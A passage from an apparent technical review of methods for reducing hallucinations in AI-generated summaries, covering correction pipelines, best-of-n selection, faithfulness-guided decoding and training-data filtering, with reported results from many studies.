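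| Critique | Source document and the flagged sentence | The faulty words, what is wrong with them, and a suggested fix | "Tuesday" is the day of the cancelled sailing, so write "Thursday". The article mentions no injuries and does not say where Oban is, so delete both. |
| Refine | Source document, whole summary and all critiques | A new summary | "Ferries from Oban will resume on Thursday after an engine failure." |

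The detector reads every sentence but passes only those it flags to the critique stage. A developer can also leave stages out. *MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions on summaries of media interviews, meetings and chat conversations. The scores below are the average ratings, from 0 to 100, that the checker MiniCheck gave the summaries' sentences.

| Pipeline | Interviews | Meetings | Chat |
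|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Refine only (GPT-4o) | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Detect and refine (Claude, GPT-4o) | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Critique and refine (GPT-4o) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| All three stages (GPT-4o) | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| All three stages (several models in debate) | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

When GPT-4o rewrote the meeting summaries without a detector or critique, they became about five points less faithful. Adding a detector prevented most of that drop, but the rewritten summaries were more faithful than the originals only when the rewriter also received a critique.

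For the last row, Wan and colleagues replaced single models with pairs that debate. Each model answers, reads the other's answer and may revise its own, and this repeats until the two agree or reach ten rounds. The researchers tried two copies of GPT-4o, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of each, and tested every stage separately.

Pairing Claude with GPT-4o improved error detection. On the meeting summaries, Claude alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) of 77.7%, compared with 76.1% for two Claudes and 80.2% for Claude with GPT-4o. On the interviews, the mixed pair scored 1.6 points higher than the better single model. Each test had fewer than 330 sentences, so chance could explain part of these gains.

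Critiques improved slightly when the models chose between finished critiques, but not when each model rewrote its own after reading the other's. Debate barely helped at the refine stage. Two instances of Claude that kept revising their versions of the summary in response to each other scored 79.1, below the 82.8 that Claude scored alone.

The final recipe therefore uses the mixed pair to detect errors, two instances of Claude to write the critiques and two instances of GPT-4o to refine the summary. It scored highest on all three datasets, but its MiniCheck lead over GPT-4o alone was not statistically significant on any of them.

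Detection is the weakest stage. The critics identified the same error as human annotators at least 95% of the time when the annotators had already marked the faulty sentences. That fell to between 67% and 70% when the critics relied on the best automatic detector, mainly because it missed about 29% of the faulty sentences, which therefore never reached the critic or the rewriter.

### Editing in several rounds

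A rewrite can leave errors in place or add new ones, so the new version may need to be checked and edited again. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) use one language model alternately as critic and editor. The critic rates a summary from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful), and the editor rewrites any summary rated below 5. In the versions of the method that work better, the editor identifies the faulty words, and sometimes the type of error, before rewriting. The process ends when the critic gives a 5 or after five rounds.

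The tests used four models and summaries that older systems had written for CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. Faithfulness kept improving for up to four rounds, and only a few summaries needed a fifth. Neither the number of errors in a summary nor its initial score predicted how many rounds it would need.

The size of the improvement depends on the checker. With Llama 3.3 70B as critic and editor, the average score on QAFactEval, a checker based on question answering, rose from 2.43 to 3.64. CompEdit, the small model that deletes unsupported entities, reached only 2.68. But the score from Goyal and Durrett's checker rose only from 0.795 to 0.803, and FactCC's from 0.374 to 0.392. On a second dataset, which included corrections written by people, Llama's edits scored higher than the human ones on QAFactEval (2.67 against 2.55) but lower on Goyal and Durrett's checker. The QAFactEval gains therefore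 probably overstate the improvement. The paper also reports an "editing success rate" of up to 98.75%, but this is the share of unfaithful summaries that the editor changed at all, whether or not the change was right.

Revision stops when the critic approves the summary, but the critic's balanced accuracy was only 65% to 75%, depending on the model and the dataset. Each extra round gives it another chance to approve a summary that is still wrong.

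Asking Mixtral to find the faulty words first improved its edits of XSum summaries, even though the words it picked overlapped little with those human annotators had marked. Its edits scored 2.71 on QAFactEval, only slightly below the 2.75 they scored when the prompt contained the human markings, and above the 2.55 they scored when the prompt did not ask about errors. Identifying the correct type of error mattered more. Edits scored 2.77 when humans supplied the type and 2.46 when Mixtral had to work it out.

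### What a correction can lose

A corrector can make a summary more faithful by cutting whatever looks doubtful. Suppose a summary stated that 150 ferry passengers spent the night in a school hall, but the number in the source was 140. Deleting the sentence would remove the error, but changing 150 to 140 would also keep the information.

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on summaries from nine domains. GPT-4o scored each summary on faithfulness (the share of its sentences without a factual error), completeness (the share of the document's key facts that the summary covers) and conciseness (the share of its sentences that contain a key fact). All the correctors in the table use the same small Llama model to rewrite. ACUEval splits the summary into small facts and checks each one.

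| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Detect, critique, refine | 81.2 | 42.8 | 76.7 |
| ACUEval | 80.8 | 43.8 | 81.9 |
| Feedback on all three qualities | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

The two methods that correct only for faithfulness each raised it by about three points and lowered completeness by about as much. Conciseness did not fall, which makes sense if these methods mostly delete text. Correcting only for conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points. Faithfulness also fell by 1.3 points, but that drop was not statistically significant.

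Somewhat unexpectedly, correcting only for completeness raised faithfulness by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the 2.7 points from a comparable prompt about faithfulness alone. Part of the gain may come from adding accurate sentences, which lowers the share of sentences with an error even if every error stays in the summary.

Most of the recovery in completeness came from giving the model feedback on all three qualities in one prompt, which worked better than addressing them one after another. ReFeed also trains the model on about 7,700 examples of long reasoning in which a larger model weighed the three kinds of feedback against each other and could reject feedback that seemed wrong. This training raised faithfulness by 2.6 points and completeness by 4.0.

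### Evidence from outside the source

Some correctors look for evidence on the web or in an encyclopedia, which tests whether a claim is factual, not whether it is faithful. Such a corrector would keep the phrase about Scotland, because a web search would confirm it. If the company later moved the first sailing to Friday, the corrector might change a faithful "Thursday" to "Friday". That would help a passenger but mislead a lawyer who needs to know what the company originally announced. A web search is also unlikely to find anything relevant to private documents, such as a patient's notes.

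Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) directly compared sources of evidence in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*. They tested two correction methods, CoVe and RARR, with GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries from SummEdits, a benchmark built by altering words in good summaries. In both methods, the model writes questions about the summary, answers them from the available evidence, and rewrites the summary to fit the answers.

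The source article was the best evidence. With it, RARR scored 67 out of 100 for factuality, against 60 with the best search engine. An entailment model gave the corrected summaries an average 19% probability of contradicting the original good ones when the evidence was the article, and 30% to 40% when it came from search engines. CoVe showed the same pattern. Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs external search, but RARR scored slightly higher on factuality when GPT-4o mini answered the questions from memory (62) than it did with search. Search did better on overall quality, by 69 to 65.

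One summary reported that the founder of Ozy Media, a struggling start-up, had been arrested on fraud charges, and the altered version called the company thriving. RARR corrected the error and left the rest of the sentence mostly unchanged. CoVe added the founder's name and said that the company had shut down and its chairman had stepped down. It also stated both that the founder had been arrested and that there was no news of an arrest. CoVe rewrites more freely because its prompt contains no worked examples, while RARR's has six. When 25 people rated ten corrected summaries, RARR averaged 0.68 out of 1 and CoVe averaged 0.54.

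*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) checks each claim in a summary against the start of the source article and results from Wikipedia and a web search. Two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average exceeds 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrites the claim. On 100 SummEdits summaries, the factuality score rose only from 81 to 82. The system left the 43 sound summaries unchanged and raised the score for the 57 faulty ones from 67 to 69. When a Llama model replaced Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits.

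The voting rule probably explains some of this caution. If one model rates an error as certain and the other finds none, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stands. An invented detail that no source mentions may also go undetected, because nothing contradicts it.

Xie and Ni report a 22-point lead over RARR with Bing, but they copied RARR's score from Vladika and colleagues' paper, and their own summaries already beat that score by 21 points before correction. In a human evaluation of 50 summaries, average reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, which is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the system had changed one summary in ten, the changed summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each.

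*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) weighs conflicting evidence in a more elaborate way, though it corrects long answers to questions, not summaries. One model splits the answer into single claims, and the system runs a Google search for each. A model then estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict the claims and the other passages. The system combines these estimates in a network of probabilities to compute how likely each claim is to be true given all the evidence. Every claim starts at 0.5, and a passage from a reliable source starts at, say, 0.99. Claims that end above 0.5 pass. The rest go to a rewriting model, along with the evidence against the false ones, and the system keeps the new answer only if a larger share of its claims is supported.

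People checked FactCorrector's corrections to 30 answers, which originally had an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. It fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims, or about 1.6 per answer, but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, or about 1.2 per answer. The automatic results look better, with the share of supported claims rising by 21 percentage points on average, but the program that guides the corrections also did the scoring.

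FactCorrector can also use a fixed collection of documents as evidence. If that collection held only the source document, the same method would test faithfulness.

### A commercial corrector

Vectara's Hallucination Corrector uses only the documents the customer supplies, so it tests faithfulness. According to Vectara's documentation page *Hallucination correction*, the customer sends a generated summary and one or more source documents, and the service returns a corrected summary and a description of what it changed and why. It is meant to make only the changes needed to match the sources. The programming reference page *Corrects hallucinations in generated text based on source documents* adds that a summary with no detected hallucination comes back unchanged. If the service finds the entire text unsupported, it returns an empty string as a recommendation to remove the text.

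All the available performance figures are Vectara's own. At the tool's launch in May 2025, the company said it cut hallucination rates to below 1% for language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Vectara made that claim before it introduced a harder leaderboard test later that year. Vectara's *HCMBench*, a post about its own benchmark for correctors, reports large improvements over uncorrected text on four public datasets. Those results were determined by a majority vote of three checkers, one of which is Vectara's.

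An earlier post, Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, is more informative about failures. A previous version of the corrector did poorly on summaries by Falcon-7B, a small model that often added long passages from its own knowledge. One source document listed only the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*, but Falcon's summary described a student who uses a dating website after a break-up. The corrector removed the break-up and left the dating website. Vectara explains that the corrector had learned to make small edits rather than delete large pieces of text.

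### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

The main objection to using a language model as a corrector is that a model that misread a document once may misread it again. *SAFE* (2026), which covers questions that take several steps to answer, argues that a model may fail to identify its own invalid steps, especially when the error depends on evidence. Much of the concern goes back to 2023 work by Jie Huang and colleagues. They found that models often failed to repair their own reasoning without informative outside signals, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026).

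Those models date from 2023, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. But similar problems appear in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Models that checked their own answers over several rounds caught more of the wrong ones but increasingly failed to recognise the right ones, and overall they broke more answers than they fixed. Greater ability may not solve this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

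Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning problems, where a model that checks its answer has nothing new to consult. Summarisation is easier to check because the model can compare each sentence with the source document. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b correct answers to history questions from memory alone, the answers became much less accurate, whereas FactCorrector, which had search results, left their accuracy about the same. However, the summariser also had the document when it made the mistake, so access to the source does not guarantee that a second reading will catch it. The multi-round experiments do not settle whether models can catch their own mistakes this way, because older systems wrote the original summaries and the models checked their own work only from the second round on.

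Using a different model as the checker answers the objection most directly. The best evidence for this approach comes from Wan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and Claude together detected errors slightly better than two copies of either. Xie and Ni also kept the rewriting model out of the jury for this reason, but their system still missed most errors.

Another approach is to separate the stages, even if one model performs them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a critique does not become external evidence just because a second call to a model produced it. Separation still seems to help, perhaps because a model does better with one task at a time. Lee and colleagues ran the critic and the editor in separate sessions, and found that the editor changed far fewer unfaithful summaries when the two shared a session. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a detector's explanation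 of its verdict matched the human critique for at most 57% of faulty sentences, compared with up to 69.5% when critique was a separate stage.

Feedback can also identify specific errors instead of rating the whole summary. *AgenticSum* (2026) assigns separate roles for finding and correcting unsupported passages in clinical summaries, and reports fewer severe hallucinations without extra training, although subtle omissions remain. Another clinical system, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, returns marked errors to the model until the detector finds none or the system reaches a limit. Such feedback can also come from a small specialized model, such as the 4-billion-parameter one that *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) trains to detect, locate, explain and correct hallucinations.

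Specific feedback can still be wrong, and a model that follows it without checking it will damage good sentences. Yun and colleagues tested this by using feedback from an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. Faithfulness fell by 3.2 points for a model that simply received the feedback on all three qualities, and by 1.9 points for ReFeed, which was trained to check the feedback.

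## Choosing the most faithful of several candidate summaries

Rewriting a summary can damage it. Candidate selection avoids this risk by scoring several candidate summaries with a checker and keeping the highest-scoring one unedited. The candidates can come from beam search, which produces k finished texts and normally discards all but the most probable, or from sampling the model k times. Chen and colleagues' corrector also ends with a ranking step, but it ranks edited versions of a single summary.

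Selection can find a faithful summary only if the model has written one. If each candidate had a 30% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, ten candidates would include at least one faithful summary 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But real candidates are not independent, and those from beam search are often near-copies. In *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, Sridhar and Visser (2022) describe a case where BART summarised an article about the tennis player Venus Williams, who had been in a car accident that led to a man's death. All five candidates said that Williams had died, so even a perfect checker could not have picked a faithful one. The candidates differed mainly in whether they attributed the news to the police, to "reports" or to nobody.

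A more varied pool can contain better candidates for the checker to choose from. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) used ROUGE-1 to score the best candidate in pools of summaries for CNN/DailyMail. The most probable beam search candidate scored 44.2, and the best of 15 scored 51.1. With a variant of beam search that favours dissimilar candidates, the best of 15 scored 54.3, and the best of 60 from four generation methods scored 57.7. These scores measure overlap with the reference summary rather than faithfulness, but they suggest that summarisers often discard better summaries than the ones they return.

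The checker's errors are a second limit on this method. Suppose 30% of candidates are faithful, and the checker accepts 90% of the faithful ones and 20% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 27 faithful and 14 unfaithful summaries, so a summary picked at random from those it accepts is faithful 66% of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't make a passing summary more likely to be faithful.

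### An early failure with entailment models

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried selection with entailment models as checkers. They gave a summary S with n sentences the score

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, sⱼ) is the model's estimate of the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ. Each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and the summary gets the average. One weakness of this formula is that a sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of an article may score badly, because neither part supports all of it.

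Crowd workers labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's own ranking put an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of these articles. Two of the five entailment models did worse, and two did slightly better, at 38% to 39%. The fifth, based on BERT, cut the rate to 28.0%, replacing 25 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 10 correct summaries with incorrect ones.

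The team then used a model to choose among all 100 beam search candidates for new articles. The BERT model was not available for this test, so they used ESIM, one of the two models that had helped slightly. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Later work, including a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, mistakenly attributes this result to the best ranker, which was not used in this test. The rise could easily be chance, since ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and did the reverse for 14.

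Even so, the entailment models were poor at judging summaries. In a separate test on 373 pairs of sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect, the best model chose the incorrect sentence 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people. Falke and colleagues suggest that this was because the models were trained on kinds of text other than news and relied too much on shared words. For example, one article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to the candidate sentence "the home was built for inspection". The larger pool may also have hurt the results, because among 100 candidates at least one incorrect summary is more likely to get a high score.

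### Combining checkers and looking ahead

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, had more success by combining four checkers. They generated ten candidates with BART and beam search, and ranked them by

0.29 F − 0.29 D + 1.97 B + 0.94 Q − 1.91.

F is the score from FactCC, and Q is the score from QuestEval, a checker based on question answering. B is BS-Fact, which measures how closely each word in the summary matches the meaning of some word in the source. D is the error rate from Goyal and Durrett's checker of grammatical links, so its weight is negative. The researchers chose the weights by linear regression to bring the total as close as possible to human judgements of faithfulness.

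Relying on a single checker can be misleading. When Wan and colleagues ranked XSum candidates by FactCC alone, the chosen summaries' FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 41.9, but the other three scores barely moved. Ranking by the combination raised FactCC almost as much, to 40.1, and also cut Goyal and Durrett's error rate from 63.5 to 51.5. Even so, the combination correlated only weakly with human ratings on a test set, at 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best single checker.

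Their second method, lookahead, applies a checker while the model is still writing. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, completes the summary from each one, and scores the completed versions. It then chooses the token yₜ with the highest value of

log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · h(completed summary, x),

where x is the source document, h is the checker's score and w sets how much that score counts. Suppose the summariser has written "Oban ferry failure" and is choosing between "injures" and "strands". It completes both, perhaps as "injures two passengers" and "strands 140 passengers", and the second gets the higher h. On XSum w was 55, so an advantage of 0.02 in h adds 1.1 to the total, enough to choose a word that the model considers only a third as probable. After choosing, the system discards the completions and repeats the process for the next word.

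The team used BS-Fact for h because it is quick to compute, and they combined lookahead with beam search. Human raters then judged 200 summaries per method on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which the raters found no factual error.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| Most probable token each time | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 98.0 |
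| Beam search and ranking | 49.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search and lookahead | 56.5 | 98.5 |

With samples of this size, the six-point gain from ranking on XSum could be chance, but the 13-point gain from lookahead probably is not. Lookahead can do more because it can steer the model away from an invented detail before the detail appears, while ranking can only choose among ten finished summaries. Still, more than 40% of lookahead's XSum summaries contained an error. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search already scored 98%, so there was almost no room for improvement.

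A summariser can become more faithful simply by copying. On XSum, lookahead made the wording 7% less original than beam search did, but raised the share of error-free summaries by 30%. Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative on both datasets, even though these summaries had lower ROUGE scores. The main drawback is the computation required, since the model writes five complete summaries to choose each word. Wan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the selected summaries, which avoids most of this computation.

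### Entailment scores during the search

Sridhar and Visser had used a similar idea in 2022, with an entailment model as the checker. For each partial summary in the beam, their system considers several possible next words and completes the text from each. The entailment model estimates the probability that the source supports the completed text, and the system ranks the options by a weighted average,

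(1 − α) · P(next word) + α · P(entailment).

The system waits until a partial summary reaches a minimum number of words, because short openings tend to lead to the same completion. It also directs the model's attention to the parts of the article most relevant to the summary so far. In the Venus Williams example, ordinary beam search (α = 0) produces five summaries in which she dies. With α = 0.2, the candidates say that she was at fault for the crash or under investigation over the man's death.

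The average results are less impressive. Four people rated 50 summaries from the two datasets for faithfulness, and the mean rose from 3.37 out of 5 with beam search to 3.48 with the new method. FactEdit, the corrector trained on errors from a language model, scored 3.32, slightly below beam search without correction. Automatic checkers gave conflicting results for the new method on XSum and rated it worse than beam search on CNN/DailyMail, where the FactCC score fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Sridhar and Visser attribute this to the checkers being inconsistent across datasets, but a gain of 0.11 points on 50 summaries is not strong evidence that the checkers are wrong.

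Completing the summary before checking it can also mislead the search. If the model has written "Ferries from Oban will resume" and the trial completion adds two injured passengers, the whole text fails, although the opening was fine. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains an entailment model to judge unfinished text directly. A partial summary counts as supported if some sensible completion of it would be supported. "Ferries from Oban will resume on" passes because "Thursday" could follow, but it fails if the next word is "Tuesday".

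To create training examples, GPT-4 marked the unsupported words in faulty summaries. The opening of a summary counts as supported if it stops before the first marked passage and as unsupported if it includes the whole passage. The resulting checker has only 1 billion parameters. On openings of summaries in which people had marked the errors, it scored 47.6 on F1, which combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. MiniCheck, which was trained on complete sentences, scored 33.3. Errors near the start of a sentence remain hard to detect, with an F1 of 27.0 in the first third. Still, using the checker to guide generation made a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as faithful as the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

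### Backtracking

Sometimes the words a model has already written leave it no faithful way to continue. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text about someone who lives with a dog. If the summary begins "I live in", the model has to name a place, and the text mentions none. The paper's method, CoBa, detects the problem because no next word has a high probability. It then deletes "in", tries "with" instead, and produces "I live with my dog."

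CoBa rejects a word if its probability is below a threshold, 0.2 in most of the tests. A stricter version also rejects words whose meaning is too far from that of every word in the source. If no acceptable word exists, CoBa deletes the previous word and tries again, going back as far as necessary. After too many steps, it generates the summary in the ordinary way, which happened in less than 3% of cases at moderate thresholds.

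CoBa needs no separate checker, and it worked about as well as lookahead. On XSum articles, Flan-T5 scored 72.3 out of 100 on AlignScore, a checker related to entailment models, when it chose the most probable word at each step. Lookahead raised the score to 76.7, and the stricter version of CoBa raised it to 79.1. The test was easier than usual because the researchers had restored each article's missing first sentence. A more capable LLaMA model improved only from 79.8 to 80.5.

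Neither of CoBa's rules tests whether a statement is true to the source. The distance rule accepts "Tuesday" in the ferry summary because the word appears in the article, and the probability rule also accepts it if the model is confident. But CoBa removed "United" from "Scunthorpe United" because the article called the football club only "Scunthorpe". The distance rule is therefore better suited to catching additions than intrinsic errors.

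### Beam search and sampling in newer models

Large language models usually generate text by sampling, which gives more varied output than beam search. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, measured how much this variety reduces faithfulness. The table gives AlignScore results on XSum articles.

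| Model | Beam search | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7 billion) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

Sampling was worse for every model, but the gap was about 20 points for the two newer models and over 40 for the older two. On a dataset of Reddit posts, the gap was smaller still, at under 8 points for Llama. The two newer models are small by current standards, so the table does not show how much the choice matters for the largest models.

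Sampled candidates are, on average, less faithful than the summary beam search would have returned, so selecting among them starts from a lower baseline. Beam search gives more faithful candidates but less variety to choose from. Llama's second-best candidate scored 85.3 on average, almost the same as its best, and the two were usually very similar in wording. Ye and colleagues point out that the top beam search candidate is not always the most faithful one for a particular document, so a checker can still improve on it.

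### Choosing among samples from a large model

Selecting among finished summaries, usually called best-of-n, requires only their text. A developer can therefore use it with any model, including those that don't give access to the word probabilities that lookahead and backtracking require.

Recent work has tried to make the selection less dependent on one checker. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, present ConSUM, which also measures whether a candidate agrees with the model's other attempts. The model writes 16 candidates and 64 further summaries for comparison. If nearly all of the 64 say that ferries resume on Thursday, a candidate that says Tuesday loses points. The final score is

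0.75 × consensus + 0.25 × support from the source,

after rescaling both parts to make them comparable. Consensus is the candidate's average agreement with the 64 summaries according to MENLI, a measure based on entailment. Support comes from FENICE or FIZZ, two checkers that split a summary into small facts and compare each with the source. The risk in this approach is that a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. A pool in which most summaries say that Venus Williams died would count against the one that says she survived.

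When Llama-3 wrote the summaries, consensus did not help on the most relevant measure. The table shows FIZZ scores when FENICE supplied the support score, so that the same metric was not used both to select summaries and to evaluate them.

| Selection method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Consensus only | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Support from the source only | 31.1 | 27.4 |
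| Both (ConSUM) | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Highest-scoring candidate in the pool | 55.7 | 50.8 |

ConSUM did better than no selection but worse than choosing by support alone. It did better than support alone on MENLI's comparison with the reference summaries, but some advantage is expected there because ConSUM also uses MENLI to measure consensus. The last row suggests that the pools contained much better summaries than any method found, but it exaggerates the gap because picking the highest FIZZ score also favors summaries that FIZZ scores too highly.

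Human raters saw little difference in factuality when they scored BART's summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. On a 5-point scale, the summaries scored 4.79 without selection, 4.87 with ConSUM using FENICE, 4.77 with ConSUM using FIZZ, and 4.74 with consensus alone. As in the 2023 ratings, CNN/DailyMail left little room for improvement. The raters did not compare ConSUM with selection by support alone.

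Selection can also work on individual sentences instead of whole summaries. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, split the candidates into sentences and build a new summary from the best ones, up to a fixed number. The selector favours sentences that are relevant and faithful, and avoids repetition. If one candidate gives the right sailing date but follows it with a made-up injury, and another gives the wrong date but follows it with an accurate sentence, this method can keep the good sentence from each. It improved faithfulness scores on four datasets, most when summarising several documents at once, but reduced overlap with the reference summaries. Human raters found the assembled summaries more consistent with the source and more concise, but slightly less coherent, since the sentences came from different drafts.

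## Training on cleaned, contrasted and marked examples

Faithfulness training changes the base summariser itself. The simplest methods keep ordinary supervised training but alter either the examples or the loss, which is the number that training minimises.

The ordinary loss for a reference summary is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million, and it has no upper limit. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that a model must therefore account for every reference, even a bad one, to avoid a large loss. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news texts and their headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text, the same fault as in XSum's references. Larger models can also learn to hallucinate from references.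 In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations.

### Filtering and tagging the examples

The most direct remedy is to remove the bad references. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) checked whether every name in a reference summary appeared in the source document. They deleted any sentence containing a missing name, or dropped the whole example if that was the summary's only sentence. This cut XSum's training set from 203,540 examples to 135,155 but removed almost nothing from CNN/DailyMail.

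Training BART on the filtered XSum data raised the share of names in its summaries that appeared in the source from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.6 to 45.4. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be on ordinary articles, because the team tested only on articles whose reference summaries passed the same filter. The filter also does not check dates or numbers.

An entailment model can judge the whole reference instead. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) applied one to XLSum, a collection of BBC articles in 45 languages built the same way as XSum. On average, only 41% of a language's references passed, ranging from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. They then compared filtering with control tags, which keep all the data. Each training document starts with a marker that shows whether its reference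 passed. After training, every new document is given the "passed" marker.

People rated 100 summaries per language. The table includes two versions of each model saved during training, one with the best ROUGE score and one with the best entailment score.

| Training data | Version chosen by | Entailment score | Fully supported (%) | Good summary (%) | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
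| All examples | ROUGE | 64.3 | 44 | 37 | 0.93 |
| All examples | Entailment | 67.8 | 47 | 40 | 0.88 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 46 | 39 | 0.89 |
| Filtered | Entailment | 76.5 | 52 | 45 | 0.87 |
| Tagged | ROUGE | 72.2 | 49 | 41 | 1.00 |
| Tagged | Entailment | 71.4 | 47 | 40 | 0.81 |
| Human references | – | – | 31 | 27 | 1.00 |

Filtering did best, and tags helped less. But some of the benefit of filtering did not come from cleaner data. When Aharoni and colleagues trained a model on a random subset the same size as the filtered one, its entailment score was 69.6. With model versions chosen by ROUGE, the improvement was about two-thirds as large as the one from filtering. They trained each model only once, so the exact share is uncertain.

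One possible explanation is that summarisers learn to hallucinate late in training. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested models at ten stages of training. The models learned to copy from the article early, but on XSum they gradually made more factual errors as training went on. In one story about a suspect package at a politician's office, BART soon gave "package" a high probability and learned the unsupported word "Party" only later.

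### Ignoring what the model finds hard to learn

If unsupported details are harder to learn, training loss can be used to find them without a checker. Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, first trains the model on all examples, because early losses are a poor guide to which ones are bad. It then sets a cutoff based on the losses of the last 10,000 examples and counts any loss above it as zero, so the model learns nothing from those examples. On Gigaword, headlines with facts that weren't in the source had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. The researchers ignored the 60% of examples with the highest losses.

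Crowd workers rated the resulting headlines 3.79 for factual accuracy on average, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. However, the new system also generated many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. None of the comparison systems did this, so the ratings do not show how much the training itself contributed.

Later results were weaker. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested loss truncation with BART on five datasets. On XSum, it reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported name, date or number only from 76.9% to 72.6%. After one pass through the data, reference summaries with such unsupported details had an average loss of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the others, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. Most words in a reference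 summary are not names, dates or numbers, so its loss depends mainly on those other words.

Flores and Cohan therefore based the cutoff only on the loss for names, dates and numbers. This worked well on Cochrane, a set of medical reviews with plain-language summaries, many of which state a date that the review's abstract does not give. The share of generated summaries with unsupported details fell from 69.3% with ordinary training to 42.7% with the original loss truncation and 20.6% with the new version. But ROUGE-L also fell, from 44.7 to 37.6 and then to 21.8, a large loss even if some of the missing overlap was invented dates. On XSum, where unsupported names were no harder for the model than supported ones, 75.5% of the new version's summaries had unsupported details, a higher share than with the original.

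Goyal and colleagues apply the cutoff to single words, so the model ignores "Party" but still learns from the rest of the sentence. They report that this substantially reduces factual errors on XSum without turning the summaries into mere copies of the article.

### What filtering costs

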